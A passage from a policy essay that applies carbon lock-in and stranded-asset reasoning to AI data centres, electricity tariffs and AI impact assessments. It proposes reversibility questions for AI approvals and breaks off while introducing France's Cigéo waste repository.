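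Lock-in also has beneficiaries. Seto and colleagues use "asset specificity" to mean how closely an asset is tied to one task. The owner of an oil pipeline can't easily use it for anything else, so they have a strong reason to support policies that keep the oil flowing. A warehouse can store many kinds of goods, so its owner would care much less which ones were inside.

### How researchers measure the commitment

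Committed emissions are the future emissions from existing equipment if it runs for its whole expected life. Researchers calculate them by multiplying a year's emissions by the years remaining. A coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 30 years left has committed emissions of 150 million tonnes.

Estimates of future emissions depend heavily on how long plants are assumed to run. According to estimates that Seto and colleagues cite, the world's existing power plants would emit another 307 billion tonnes if each ran for 40 years, 578 billion if each ran for 60, and 98 billion if each ran for 20. Halving the assumed life from 40 years to 20 removes about two thirds of the emissions because it also excludes every plant that is already more than 20 years old.

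The American climate policy group C2ES (2002) found that regularly maintained equipment often lasts decades longer than its rated life, and that new technology rarely leads firms to retire old plants sooner. An estimate of lock-in based on rated lives can therefore be much too low.

Researchers also need to know how hard it would be to retire equipment early. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) combines four measures and applies them to energy equipment worldwide, comparing a high-emission future with one that keeps warming to two degrees.

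| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for coal power |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment life | Average years in operation | 45 years |
| Over-committed emissions | Lifetime emissions from equipment installed in 2015–2030, minus the amount on the two-degree path | 200 billion tonnes |
| Financial barrier | Carbon price at which early replacement pays | About $30 a tonne |
| Techno-institutional effects | Market share in 2030 on the high-emission path, divided by the share on the two-degree path | 44% ÷ 23% = 1.9 |

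To find the carbon price, Erickson and colleagues compare the full cost of the replacement, including construction, with only the running cost of the old plant, because the old plant's construction is a sunk cost. Suppose electricity from a new wind farm costs $60 per megawatt-hour in all, while an existing coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The owner should switch only if the carbon price is above (60 − 30) ÷ 1 = $30 a tonne. Below that price, the coal plant stays open, even if nobody would build a new coal plant.

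The same calculation gave about $20 a tonne for gas plants and more than $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. Cars wear out much sooner than power plants, but scrapping a working car to avoid its remaining emissions costs far more per tonne. A short life doesn't make equipment cheap to retire early, but it means the owner will soon have to decide whether to buy the same thing again. Erickson and colleagues warn that all their results depend on the two futures they chose to compare.

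### Stranded assets

A stranded asset is one that loses its value before the end of its expected life. In testimony to the US Senate's budget committee, the economist Gregor Semieniuk explained that this happens when expected demand falls after the owner has invested and the owner can't cheaply convert the asset to another use. A gas plant that the owner always expected to close after ten years isn't stranded when it closes, because the price of its electricity already allowed for that.

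Seto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. If an asset stops earning before it has paid back its construction cost, the owner has a stranded investment. If it stops later, the owner loses only expected profit. An owner with a stranded investment may also have lenders to repay, so the loss can spread to a bank or a pension fund.

The accuracy of early estimates of asset stranding is hard to judge. The best-known early warning, the Carbon Bubble report of 2011, argued that fossil fuel companies owned far more coal, oil and gas than the world could burn without dangerous warming. BusinessLIVE's *The argument against fossil fuels 10 years on* (2021) concluded that much of what the report warned of had already happened. But this was a journalist's judgement, not a systematic check of forecasts against results. It also came a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which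 raised energy prices and made many assets that were expected to be stranded very profitable for a while.

Later estimates are conditional, so they are even harder to check. Oil Change International's *Half of world's fossil fuel assets could become stranded by mid 2030s* reports research finding that about half of the world's fossil fuel assets could be worthless by 2036 if countries move to net zero emissions. If countries don't make that move and the assets keep their value, the research won't have been wrong. Forecasts of how much investment a fall in demand for AI would strand call for the same caution, because they don't include the likelihood of that fall.

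### The parts of a data centre

Companies around the world spent $770 billion on data centres in 2025, more than on either oil and gas or solar power, according to an industry estimate in HPPR's *Xcel proposes new rate scale for data centers to shield consumers* (2026). The estimate covers all data centres, not only those for AI.

One of the largest projects is Hyperion, which Meta is developing in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. Entergy (2026), whose Louisiana subsidiary will supply the electricity, announced that the site could eventually use 5 gigawatts. By comparison, Colorado's largest electricity company expects to need just under 1 gigawatt of new generation over five years for all its large new customers.

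Business Report's *Entergy, Meta strike deal that could deliver $2.6B in customer savings* describes a $27 billion financing partnership between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Blue Owl owns most of it and Meta keeps about 20%. The article also puts the project's cost at $10 billion, probably an earlier estimate for a smaller plan. Neither total is broken down by part, so the shares in the table are invented. The lifetimes and other uses are rough judgements about a site like Hyperion.

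| Part | Likely life | Share of a cost of 100 | Use if demand for AI falls | Cost of leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 5 years | 60 | Other computing, or sale at a low price | Most of their remaining value |
| Building and cooling | Decades | 30 | Ordinary servers | Most of its value, if no tenant wants a rural site |
| Grid connection | Decades | 10 | Another large user nearby | Charges for unused capacity, and perhaps an exit fee |
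| Gas plants | About 40 years | Paid through electricity bills | Power for other customers | Whatever construction cost the data centre hasn't yet covered |
| Electricity contract | Perhaps 20 years | Paid through electricity bills | Resale, if the contract allows it | The minimum payments that remain |
| Debt | Until repaid | Pays for part of the 100 | None | Repayments continue when the site is empty |

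Resale values are the least certain part of the table. In 2025 only 1.4% of American data-centre space was vacant, so an owner who left a good site could probably have found a new tenant quickly. But an owner is most likely to want to leave when demand for AI has fallen everywhere. Other owners would then be selling the same chips and looking for the same tenants, so an estimate based on today's market would be far too high.

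We can adapt the committed emissions formula to these contracts by multiplying the minimum payment per year by the number of years left. A company that must pay at least $100 million a year for electricity for 12 more years has committed $1.2 billion.

### Why a failed data centre may stay open

Suppose a data centre cost 100 to build and equip. It costs 10 a year to run and earns 35, so its owners make 25 a year and would recover their money in four years, ignoring interest. After two years, revenue falls to 15. The chips will work for another three years, and nobody wants to buy the site.

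| | Keep running | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Earned in the first two years, after running costs | 50 | 50 |
| Earned in the next three years, after running costs | 3 × (15 − 10) = 15 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 50 |
| Loss on the original 100 | 35 | 50 |

The owners lose money either way, but they lose less by staying open. They should close only if revenue falls below 10, or if somebody offers more than 15 for the chips. The buyer would probably install the chips in another data centre, so the amount of AI computing might not change.

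Debt makes little difference to whether the data centre keeps running. If the owners had borrowed 80, a surplus of 5 a year would not come close to covering the repayments, and they would default and lose their investment. Their lenders would then face the same choice between 5 a year and nothing. They might sell the data centre for 10 to a new owner, who could run it for three years and make a profit of 5.

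A data centre can therefore become a stranded asset without anyone reversing a decision to use AI, and customers may even use more AI. If revenue fell because too many companies had built data centres, the price of computing would have dropped, and the new owner, having paid only 10, could afford to keep it low. An insurer that had thought AI too expensive for small claims might then use it for those as well, and lay off the staff who handled them.

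If revenue fell because customers had stopped using AI, the data centre would be partly idle, and cheap computing might not bring them back. The two situations could look identical in the owners' accounts. To tell whether people are relying less on AI, an observer would have to look at how much of the computing they use and what work they do with it. A crash in AI companies' share prices would not show this.

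### Where data centres differ from coal plants

Chips wear out or become outdated in a few years, which limits how long a failed data centre can keep running. In the example, new chips would cost 60 and bring in a surplus of only 5 a year, or 25 over five years. The owners would therefore not replace the old chips, and the data centre would close or switch to other work about three years after its revenue fell. A coal plant in the same position could keep running for decades.

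A data centre that operated for 45 years, the average for a coal plant, would need eight new sets of chips after the first, and its owner could decide to stop before each purchase. But chips may last longer than planned, as power plants have, which would make these decisions less frequent. Chips may also get cheaper. If equally powerful chips cost only 20 by the time the old ones failed, it would pay to buy them even at the lower revenue. Seto and colleagues point out that people often replace phones and computers that still work because companies encourage them to upgrade. A company could likewise buy new chips every few years out of habit, without reconsidering whether to continue.

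The method also relies on harm growing with use. Every hour that a coal plant runs adds roughly the same amount of carbon dioxide, so its remaining hours are a good measure of the damage to come. The harm from an hour of AI computing depends on what it is used for, which might be sorting holiday photographs or helping an attacker break into a hospital's network. Running hours don't measure dependence either. An insurer could handle all its claims with a few minutes of computing a day and have no staff left who could process them without AI, while using far more computing to design advertisements it could easily do without.

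Committed emissions apply directly to the power plants that supply a data centre. Seto and colleagues report that every 12 gigawatts of new gas plants commits about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If gas plants supplied the full 5 gigawatts at Meta's Hyperion data centre and ran like typical ones, they would commit about 0.4 billion tonnes (5 ÷ 12). The real figure could be lower, since Entergy's agreement with Meta also supports up to 2.5 gigawatts of solar power. The emissions could continue after Meta left if the plants sold their electricity to someone else.

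Data centres can often be repurposed more easily than power plants. A data centre full of AI chips can run scientific simulations, and with different equipment it could store files or host websites. If an AI company closes, its data centre might therefore still be useful, which makes a total loss less likely. It also means that a data centre's survival is poor evidence of continued reliance on AI.

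The calculation from *Assessing carbon lock-in* works better for the firms that use AI. Suppose AI costs an insurer £2 a claim, and a new human department would cost £12 a claim, including recruitment and training. The price of AI would have to rise by more than £10 a claim before switching back to people saved money. An insurer that had kept its old department would not have to pay for recruitment and training. If its staff could handle claims for £8 each, the threshold would fall to £6. The threshold measures the barrier to switching back, just as the carbon price measures the barrier to closing a coal plant.

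### Charging large users for electricity they don't use

Electricity companies usually recover the cost of new power plants and lines, plus a profit, from all their customers. If a company builds for a data centre that closes early or never opens, households may have to pay for the unused equipment. Many American states have responded with large-load tariffs, which are special prices and conditions for very large users. State regulators approved 29 in 2025, and by April 2026 another 77 were pending in 36 states, according to HPPR.

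The American Public Power Association reported that a survey of 55 such tariffs and similar arrangements, by the consultancy Brattle Group and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that minimum contract lengths and minimum bills were now well established. Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, adds that the typical size at which these rules apply has risen sharply since early 2025. That leaves more middle-sized data centres outside them.

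Pennsylvania's proposed model tariff, for example, would cover customers that need at least 50 megawatts at one site, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). They would sign contracts of at least five years and pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. They would also provide financial security for network upgrades and pay a fee if they scaled back their contract or left.

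Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts and the electricity company installs equipment that costs $18 million a year for 30 years, but the data centre never opens. Under an 80% minimum charge, its owner still pays $14.4 million a year for five years, or $72 million in total. Leaving aside any termination fee, the loss to other customers depends on how soon somebody else needs the capacity.

| When another user takes over | Paid by the data centre | Paid by other customers |
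|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | $72 million | $18 million |
| After 7 years | $72 million | $54 million |
| Never | $72 million | $468 million |

The 80% minimum protects other customers well during the five-year contract, but that contract covers only a sixth of the equipment's life. A regulator could therefore protect them more by lengthening the contract than by raising the minimum to 100%, which would save them only $18 million.

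E3 (2026), a consultancy, modelled the effect of a new tariff from Dominion, the main electricity company in Virginia. It estimated that if Dominion builds infrastructure for demand that never arrives, the net cost to the system would be about 86% lower than under the previous tariff. The document carries the name of CloudHQ, a data-centre company, and no large failure has yet tested the estimate.

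Tariffs that protect households from a data centre's failure can also keep a failing data centre running for longer. In the running-cost example, the owners close the data centre if revenue falls below 10. If 4 of that 10 is a minimum electricity charge that they must pay even after closing, then closing saves only 6, so they stay open until revenue falls below 6.

### The case for building

If most of what companies are building for AI will be useful in almost any future, a mistake about AI itself would not cost the public much. Supporters of the build-out can point to how electricity companies spread their fixed costs across customers. Suppose a company has fixed costs of $3 billion a year and supplies 3 gigawatts, or $1 billion per gigawatt. If a new data centre needs half a gigawatt and the existing network has room for it, the same $3 billion covers 3.5 gigawatts, or about $860 million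 per gigawatt.

If the company has to spend another $1 billion a year to serve the data centre, each gigawatt costs $4 billion ÷ 3.5, or about $1.14 billion, and everybody's bill goes up. If the company spends that money and the data centre never arrives, each gigawatt costs $1.33 billion. Existing customers gain only if the extra spending stays below $500 million a year.

Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* reports on a more detailed model by the Brattle Group and the Energy Systems Integration Group, in which a new load of this size cut other customers' rates by about 6% in the best case and raised them by about 9% in the worst. The result depended mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the new customer arrived as promised, and how much the rules required it to pay. E3 also cites a study which found that growth in demand tended to reduce average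 electricity prices in American states between 2019 and 2024. But those years came before most of the current projects, when the grid may have had more spare capacity.

Customers benefit from a fall in average costs only if electricity companies pass it on. *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (Burgess, 2026) warns that some companies calculate their rates from current costs but older, lower sales figures. This would keep rates high even when new customers cover a share of the costs.

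Power lines and substations are the best candidates for a low-regret investment, because homes, factories and electric cars can use them too. The economist Severin Borenstein notes in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that this shared use also makes it hard to decide who should pay. A substation built for a data centre may help other customers later, so charging the data centre for all of it could be unfair. But a line to a remote site where nobody else wants electricity would serve only the data centre.

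### The case that the build-out commits the public

Hyperion's supporters say households are protected. Entergy says Meta will pay the full cost of serving Hyperion, and that the agreements will save other customers about $2.65 billion over 20 years. Entergy's Louisiana company has about 1.1 million customers, so an equal split would save each about $10 a month. Households would probably save less, since factories use a lot of the electricity.

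The main dispute is over which costs count as Meta's. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, an ageing gas plant in Texas, for nearly $1.8 billion including upgrades. It says the plant is for general growth in demand and so falls outside Meta's guarantee. A consultant working for Louisiana's regulator instead attributes the purchase mainly to the power shortage that the data centre is creating. According to KPEL's *Entergy Says New Agreement With Meta Will Save Louisiana Ratepayers Billions*, the plant could add $8 to $13 a month to the average bill, which would cancel most or all of the promised saving. In July, an analyst called the purchase increasingly doubtful, according to Walton (2026), *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*.

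The commitment is also growing. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of Hyperion's gas plants had gone over its original budget and that Entergy was preparing to seek approval to build seven more. *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026) argues that the expansion pushes more risk onto Entergy's other customers. Even if Meta covers every overrun, a gas plant could outlast its contract with Meta. If Meta paid for 20 years and the plants ran for 40, other customers would be responsible for them for the remaining 20. They might then own cheap, useful plants or be paying to maintain plants that nobody needs.

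A data centre can raise household bills even when nothing new is built for it. Suppose its demand pushes the wholesale price of electricity from $40 to $50 per megawatt-hour. The data centre pays $50 for its own power, but so does every other buyer. Borenstein explains that making the data centre cover its own costs therefore doesn't prevent this increase. He also points out that nobody asks other industries to compensate people for such effects. Exporters of natural gas, for example, don't refund other buyers when they drive up its price at home. The increase is at least easy to reverse, since the price should fall again if the data centre closes, but households won't get back what they have already paid.

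Governments also become committed to data centres. Construction at Hyperion has brought thousands of jobs, and the tax revenue has paid for bonuses of up to $50,000 for the parish's teachers, KPEL reports. If Meta left, the parish would have to cut those payments or find the money elsewhere, so its officials have good reason to help the data centre stay. This is the institutional lock-in that Seto and colleagues describe, and electricity tariffs do not protect against it.

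National rules remain weak. About 200 companies have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump introduced in March 2026, but Borenstein could find no details of it beyond a press release. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit the costs that data centres can shift to other customers. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, reported that analysts thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing, and that the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the November elections.

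The argument that an investment is low-regret is convincing for grid equipment where demand is growing anyway, but much weaker for gas plants that serve one remote site. Chips are probably the largest expense, but their owners will bear most of the loss if demand fails, and the chips will be gone within a few years. The public is more exposed to losses on the cheaper infrastructure that lasts for decades. A regulator could limit this exposure by approving a power plant only if the data centre's contract covers most of the plant's life or other customers would need the plant anyway. Meta might then build less, or build somewhere with weaker rules, and Richland Parish would have to choose between accepting the risk and losing the project.

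## Reversibility in AI impact assessments

Some officials who approve AI systems already have to consider whether a system's effects are reversible. They mostly consider effects on the people the system makes decisions about, and pay much less attention to whether the organisation could stop using it. Officials approving AI systems also seldom have figures like those available to a power plant regulator, who can compare the length of a customer's contract with the life of the equipment.

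### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire, before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The answers place the system in one of four levels, and a higher level brings more duties. The table shows the levels in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* before the government amended it in June 2025. (The Secretariat sets management rules for the other departments.)

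| Level | Effects of the decisions will often be | Outside experts who review the system | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | The head of the department |
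| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments with higher-level systems also had to plan how they would recover and keep working if the system was unavailable.

In November 2024 officials circulated a draft of the amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which made reversibility part of the definition of each level. A Level IV decision, for example, would likely have "very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts". But the largest effects aren't always the hardest to undo. If a system discloses a woman's new address to her former husband, she may lose no money, but nobody can make him forget it. A wrongly stopped pension can cost someone thousands of dollars that the government can repay within a month. Neither case fits any of the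 four definitions well.

The draft no longer listed the continuity duty separately, but that doesn't show that the government dropped it. The old clause referred to a separate directive on security management, which the amendments didn't repeal. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, one aim of the changes was to make the government's policies more consistent. The clause numbers in the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance also differ from the draft's, leaving room for one more clause where the continuity duty used to be.

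### How much the answers count

A department determines its system's level by adding up points, not by reading the definitions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Reversibility and duration fall under the impact area, which has 20 questions worth up to 52 points. Questions about data are worth slightly more, up to 55. A system that scores up to 25% of the total is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and above that is Level IV.

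We can use these totals to work out how much the effects on people can matter.

| Score | Points | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere | 52 | 31% | II |
| Nothing for impact and the maximum elsewhere | 117 | 69% | III |
| The maximum everywhere | 169 | 100% | IV |

The first two rows show that the points and the definitions can give different levels, though no real system would score this way. A system whose effects were as bad and as permanent as the form allows could be in Level II, where no person has to make the final decision, while a system with no harmful effects could be in Level III.

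The Secretariat's guidance gives a maximum score for each area but not for each question. The 20 impact questions are worth an average of 2.6 points each, so if the questions on reversibility and duration carry average weight, together they are worth about 5 points, or 3% of the total. Each level spans about 42 points. If systems' scores were spread evenly, changing both answers from the mildest to the worst would move only about one system in eight to a higher level, or one in four if the two questions carried double the average weight.

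An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the impact levels. The current edition describes them as two of several factors that affect the level, along with the system's context and data. The current description is more accurate, even for the earlier questionnaire, in which impact accounted for 42 of 126 points.

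A department can also lower its score by managing risks well. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points for consultation and safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 95 points, or 56%, is at Level III, but the deduction reduces its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. Safeguards that make wrong decisions easier to undo, such as a good appeals process, count toward the same deduction as safeguards that protect people in other ways, such as removing names from data.

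The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others (World Privacy Forum, 2024). No calculation could settle whether a permanent effect on one person should count for more than the use of personal data about a million people.

### Unknown answers

If officials don't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. An official who doesn't know whether a decision's effects will last must therefore record them as brief.

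Suppose a system scores 88 points, or 52%, when the department answers that its effects are lasting and hard to reverse, and those two answers add 6 of the points. If the department doesn't know how long the effects will last or how reversible they are, the score falls to 82, or 49%, and the system drops from Level III to Level II.

Not knowing whether an effect is reversible is a reason to keep options open, and Waghmare and Sufi's review of software tools suggests that first guesses about reversibility tend to be too optimistic.

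The instruction has some merit. Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase, when they know little, and again before the system goes into use. Giving every unknown the highest score would put most early projects in the top levels, and officials would soon enter confident guesses instead. But the instruction is the same for both rounds. A better rule for the second round would be to mark the answer as unknown, apply the duties of the higher level, and set a date for finding out.

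### Recalculating benefits

Canada's departments have to publish their completed forms. One of these, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a project called Machine Learning Workload. The department wants to use machine learning to reduce the work its staff do recalculating Employment Insurance benefits.

The two kinds of reversibility don't always go together. Suppose an office with the same aim has 60 people who recalculate 1,200 files a day, or 20 each. The office then buys a system that picks out the files that don't need recalculating and handles most of the rest. The system wrongly leaves a man's benefit $400 too low, and when someone notices six months later, the office pays him the $400. An official could reasonably describe the effect as reversible and fairly short, though the man may have borrowed money in the meantime.

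Two years later, 45 of the 60 staff have moved to other work. If the office had to stop using the system, the remaining 15 could recalculate only 300 files a day. If each of them can train one newcomer at a time and training takes four months, replacing the 45 would take three rounds, or a year, and the trainers would do less of their own work meanwhile. When the office bought the system, it could have gone back within a week or so.

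None of this has to change the office's answers about the effects on the man, because the underpayment is the same either way. The loss of staff wouldn't by itself require a new assessment either. Departments must update the form on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, but here only the office has changed. The form also lists the saved work as a reason to automate, although saving that work weakens the fallback.

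The form doesn't cover everything a department could come to depend on. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department that used AI for all its translation might therefore lose its translators without having to fill in the form.

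### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the list if that use falls in an area the annex already covers and is at least as risky as those already listed.

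One of the factors the Commission must weigh under Article 7(2) is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it (point (i)). Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible under this point.

That addition is sensible, because it prevents a company from arguing that an apology and a refund undo discrimination. But the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so almost every candidate will count as hard to reverse, and the criterion will seldom distinguish one from another.

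Only the Commission applies this test. An insurer that uses AI to settle claims for flooded kitchens doesn't have to assess whether its refusals are reversible. Such claims aren't on the list, but if the Commission considered adding them, it would look at how a wrong refusal affects a family. It would also consider whether the people affected depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out; the criteria don't include the insurer's dependence on the system.

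The duties for listed uses haven't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the act in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Nobody will be able to tell for several years whether the list protects people from outcomes that are hard to undo.

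### Two voluntary methods

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has published a method called HUDERIA for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors judge how severe a harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and how far anyone could put it right. The last criterion resembles a test in the United Nations' principles on business and human rights of whether those affected can return to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. The Robodebt refunds fell well short of that standard, since many people had gone without money for years.

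ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, provides guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society, including when to do an assessment and how to document it. The guidance is voluntary, so an organisation that finds a serious, permanent effect decides for itself what to do about it.

HUDERIA comes closer than the others to covering institutions' dependence on AI, because a court or election office that can't work without a supplier's model could be a problem for the rule of law. An assessor who took that view would have grounds to ask how the court would manage without the model. But the method starts from harm to rights and public institutions, so it would give the insurer little reason to track how many claims handlers it still has.

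### What American environmental law achieved

American federal agencies have had to write about irreversibility for much longer. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, an agency that plans a major project with significant environmental effects must disclose any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a published statement. (Congress narrowed this to federal resources in 2023.) Agencies commonly treat the two words as different kinds of loss. If a road destroys an ancient burial site, the loss is irreversible. If it covers land that could have grown timber, the timber lost while the road is there is irretrievable, but trees can grow again once the road is gone.

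Unlike the AI rules, this duty covers what the agency itself uses up or gives away, as well as the effects on other people. That makes it a useful model for an organisation about to dismiss its claims handlers.

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, an agency can go ahead with its plans even if its environmental impact statement accurately describes a permanent loss. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones.

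Reversibility has had more influence on when assessments are done. American courts have required the government to complete environmental studies before it makes an irreversible commitment. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in Montana's national forests. Some leases let the government later forbid all surface activity, so selling them committed it to little. Others gave up that power, and the court required a full study before the government sold them. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the same court found that officials had studied the environmental effects of a tribe's plan to hunt whales only after signing an agreement to support it. The court ordered them to start the study again because they had already committed themselves to a result.

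These cases show that the idea can delay a commitment and force an agency to study it first. They don't show that agencies chose differently as a result, and the influence of one required passage is hard to separate from that of the rest of a long statement. Still, the timing rule would be valuable for AI. Canadian departments must complete their second assessment before a system goes into use, but the benefits office could still go back easily at that point. It made a larger commitment when it moved 45 people to other work, so an assessment just before that would have been more useful.

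### Whether the institution can stop

The AI rules address an institution's ability to stop using a system to some extent. Canada's directive included the continuity duty, and the Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed contingency planning among the directive's challenges. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must have something like a stop button, and an organisation that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it. Financial firms in the EU need exit plans for important digital services.

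But these provisions mostly deal with an interruption, a single system or a change of supplier. A continuity plan can assume that the system will be back next week, and an exit plan can consist of switching to another company's model. Canada's training rules have the same limitation. Under the 2024 draft, staff would learn to use, oversee, explain or maintain the system, but they would not have to practise the work without it.

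Requiring a person to make the final decision comes closest to preserving a fallback. If officials at Levels III and IV studied every file themselves, they would keep their skill, and the department would still have enough of them to work without the system. But the draft describes people who review the system's recommendations and can override them. A department could meet that requirement with a tenth of its old staff, and someone who approves 200 recommendations a day may forget how to decide a case alone.

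So the claim holds in a narrower form. The rules cover switching off a system to some extent, but very little in them deals with returning its work to people for good. This gap also weakens the protection of individuals. Suppose the benefits office learns that its system treats single mothers unfairly. The law requires the office to stop using it, but then 900 of the 1,200 files each day go unprocessed, and single mothers are among those waiting. Its managers will be tempted to find the evidence of unfairness unconvincing, whereas an institution that can do without its system can accept such evidence more easily.

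### Questions to add

The following draft questions would cover the missing part. Each one comes with evidence that a reviewer could check.

| Question | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|
| If the system disappeared tomorrow, how many cases a day could you handle without any AI? | Results of a recent exercise, with its length and staffing |
| How many people can do the whole task unaided, and how many could a year ago? | A staff list with the date of each person's last unaided cases |
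| How long would it take, and what would it cost, to return all the work to people at its former standard? | A range, with the time needed to recruit and train |
| Which tools, records, legal powers and contracts would you need, and which of them will this project remove? | A list, with the date on which each one ends |
| Could you find and reopen every decision the system has made if its supplier stopped cooperating? | A test on a random sample of old decisions |
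| Who can order the system to stop, and what finding would make them do it? | A named official and a written threshold |
| What change in your answers would require a new assessment? | A number, such as the fewest trained staff you can accept |

In the benefits office, the second answer would fall from 60 trained staff to 15 over two years, and the third would rise from a week to a year. If the office had set 40 trained staff as the number in the last row, it would have had to stop and reassess while it still had a workable department. It might still have let more people go, if someone had decided that the system was now so much better that keeping the old skills would be a waste.

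It would be better to report the answers beside Canada's score than to add them to it. Seven more questions at the average weight would add about 18 points out of 187, and a department with no fallback could offset them by using less sensitive data. The two results could appear as "Level II; can return to human work within six weeks, as of May 2026". Departments could then need higher approval if returning to human work would take longer than the public could tolerate going without the service.

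### Objections

The most obvious objection is that officials already have enough forms to fill in. Canada's questionnaire has grown from 85 questions to 106, counting those about safeguards. The EU amended its AI Act partly because complying was more burdensome than expected, and it softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI because of the burden on smaller firms. Assessments can also take years. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that American environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average.

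A short filter would reduce the burden by letting an organisation skip the questions if AI does only a small part of a task, or if the task could stop for a month without serious harm. A museum that uses AI to suggest captions, for example, doesn't need a fallback plan. An organisation with a good continuity plan will also already have some of the answers.

Guesswork is a more serious problem. Nobody can know in advance what it will cost to rebuild a department in five years, which is close to Croy's objection to Collingridge. The third question in the table requires a forecast, and early answers to it will probably be poor. An organisation can answer most of the others by counting or testing things now. For example, a manager can find out how many people handled a case unaided last month.

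Assessments can also become box-ticking, because a department that wants its project approved fills in its own form and could write "manual process available" without having tried one. The World Privacy Forum warns that such tools can fall short of what people want them to do when measurements are misused. Publishing the answers would help somewhat, because former staff and journalists could dispute them. Outside reviewers would also help, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* includes labour unions and professional associations among the groups that can supply them. Members of these groups may know better than senior managers whether anyone can still do the work. At Commonwealth Bank, staff and their union pointed out that calls were rising.

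A reviewer could also ask the department to demonstrate that it can work without the system, rather than submit a document. The department would pick 50 files at random and have its staff process them with the system switched off while the reviewer watched. If it couldn't spare anyone who knew how to do this, the reviewer would record that as the result.

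## Reversibility as a condition of investment

A reviewer who watches a department fail to process 50 files by hand may still have no power to stop its project. A funder has more influence, because it can refuse to pay for the next stage until the department shows that it can still change course. France is trying something like this with Cigéo, a planned repository for its most radioactive waste. Andra, the national waste agency, wants to build it in a layer of clay 500 metres below eastern France and run it for up to 150 years.

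### What French law requires

A French law of June 2006 chose deep disposal for radioactive waste and required the repository to be reversible, but left the conditions to a later law (Assemblée nationale, 2016). The licence already had to set a minimum reversibility period of at least 100 years (ASN, 2016). In 2014, witnesses told members of parliament that they couldn't work out the cost of managing the waste until lawmakers defined "reversibility" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2014). A company that puts the word into an AI contract without defining it would have the same problem estimating its costs.

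In July 2016, the law defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025) quotes the methods the law prescribes, which include building gradually, keeping the design adaptable and operating flexibly. Andra must also be able to get the waste back out (retrievability).

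The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), in *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011), distinguishes reversibility, which applies to decisions, from retrievability, which applies to the waste itself. If France decided in 2070 to put no more waste underground, it would reverse a decision without retrieving any waste. Neither idea implies a plan to reverse decisions or retrieve waste. The NEA says a country that expects to want its waste again should store it rather than dispose of it.

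### The retrievability scale

NEA's *Compréhension internationale des notions de réversibilité des décisions et récupérabilité des déchets* (2011) divides the life of a waste package into six levels.

| Level | Where the package is | How to get it back | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
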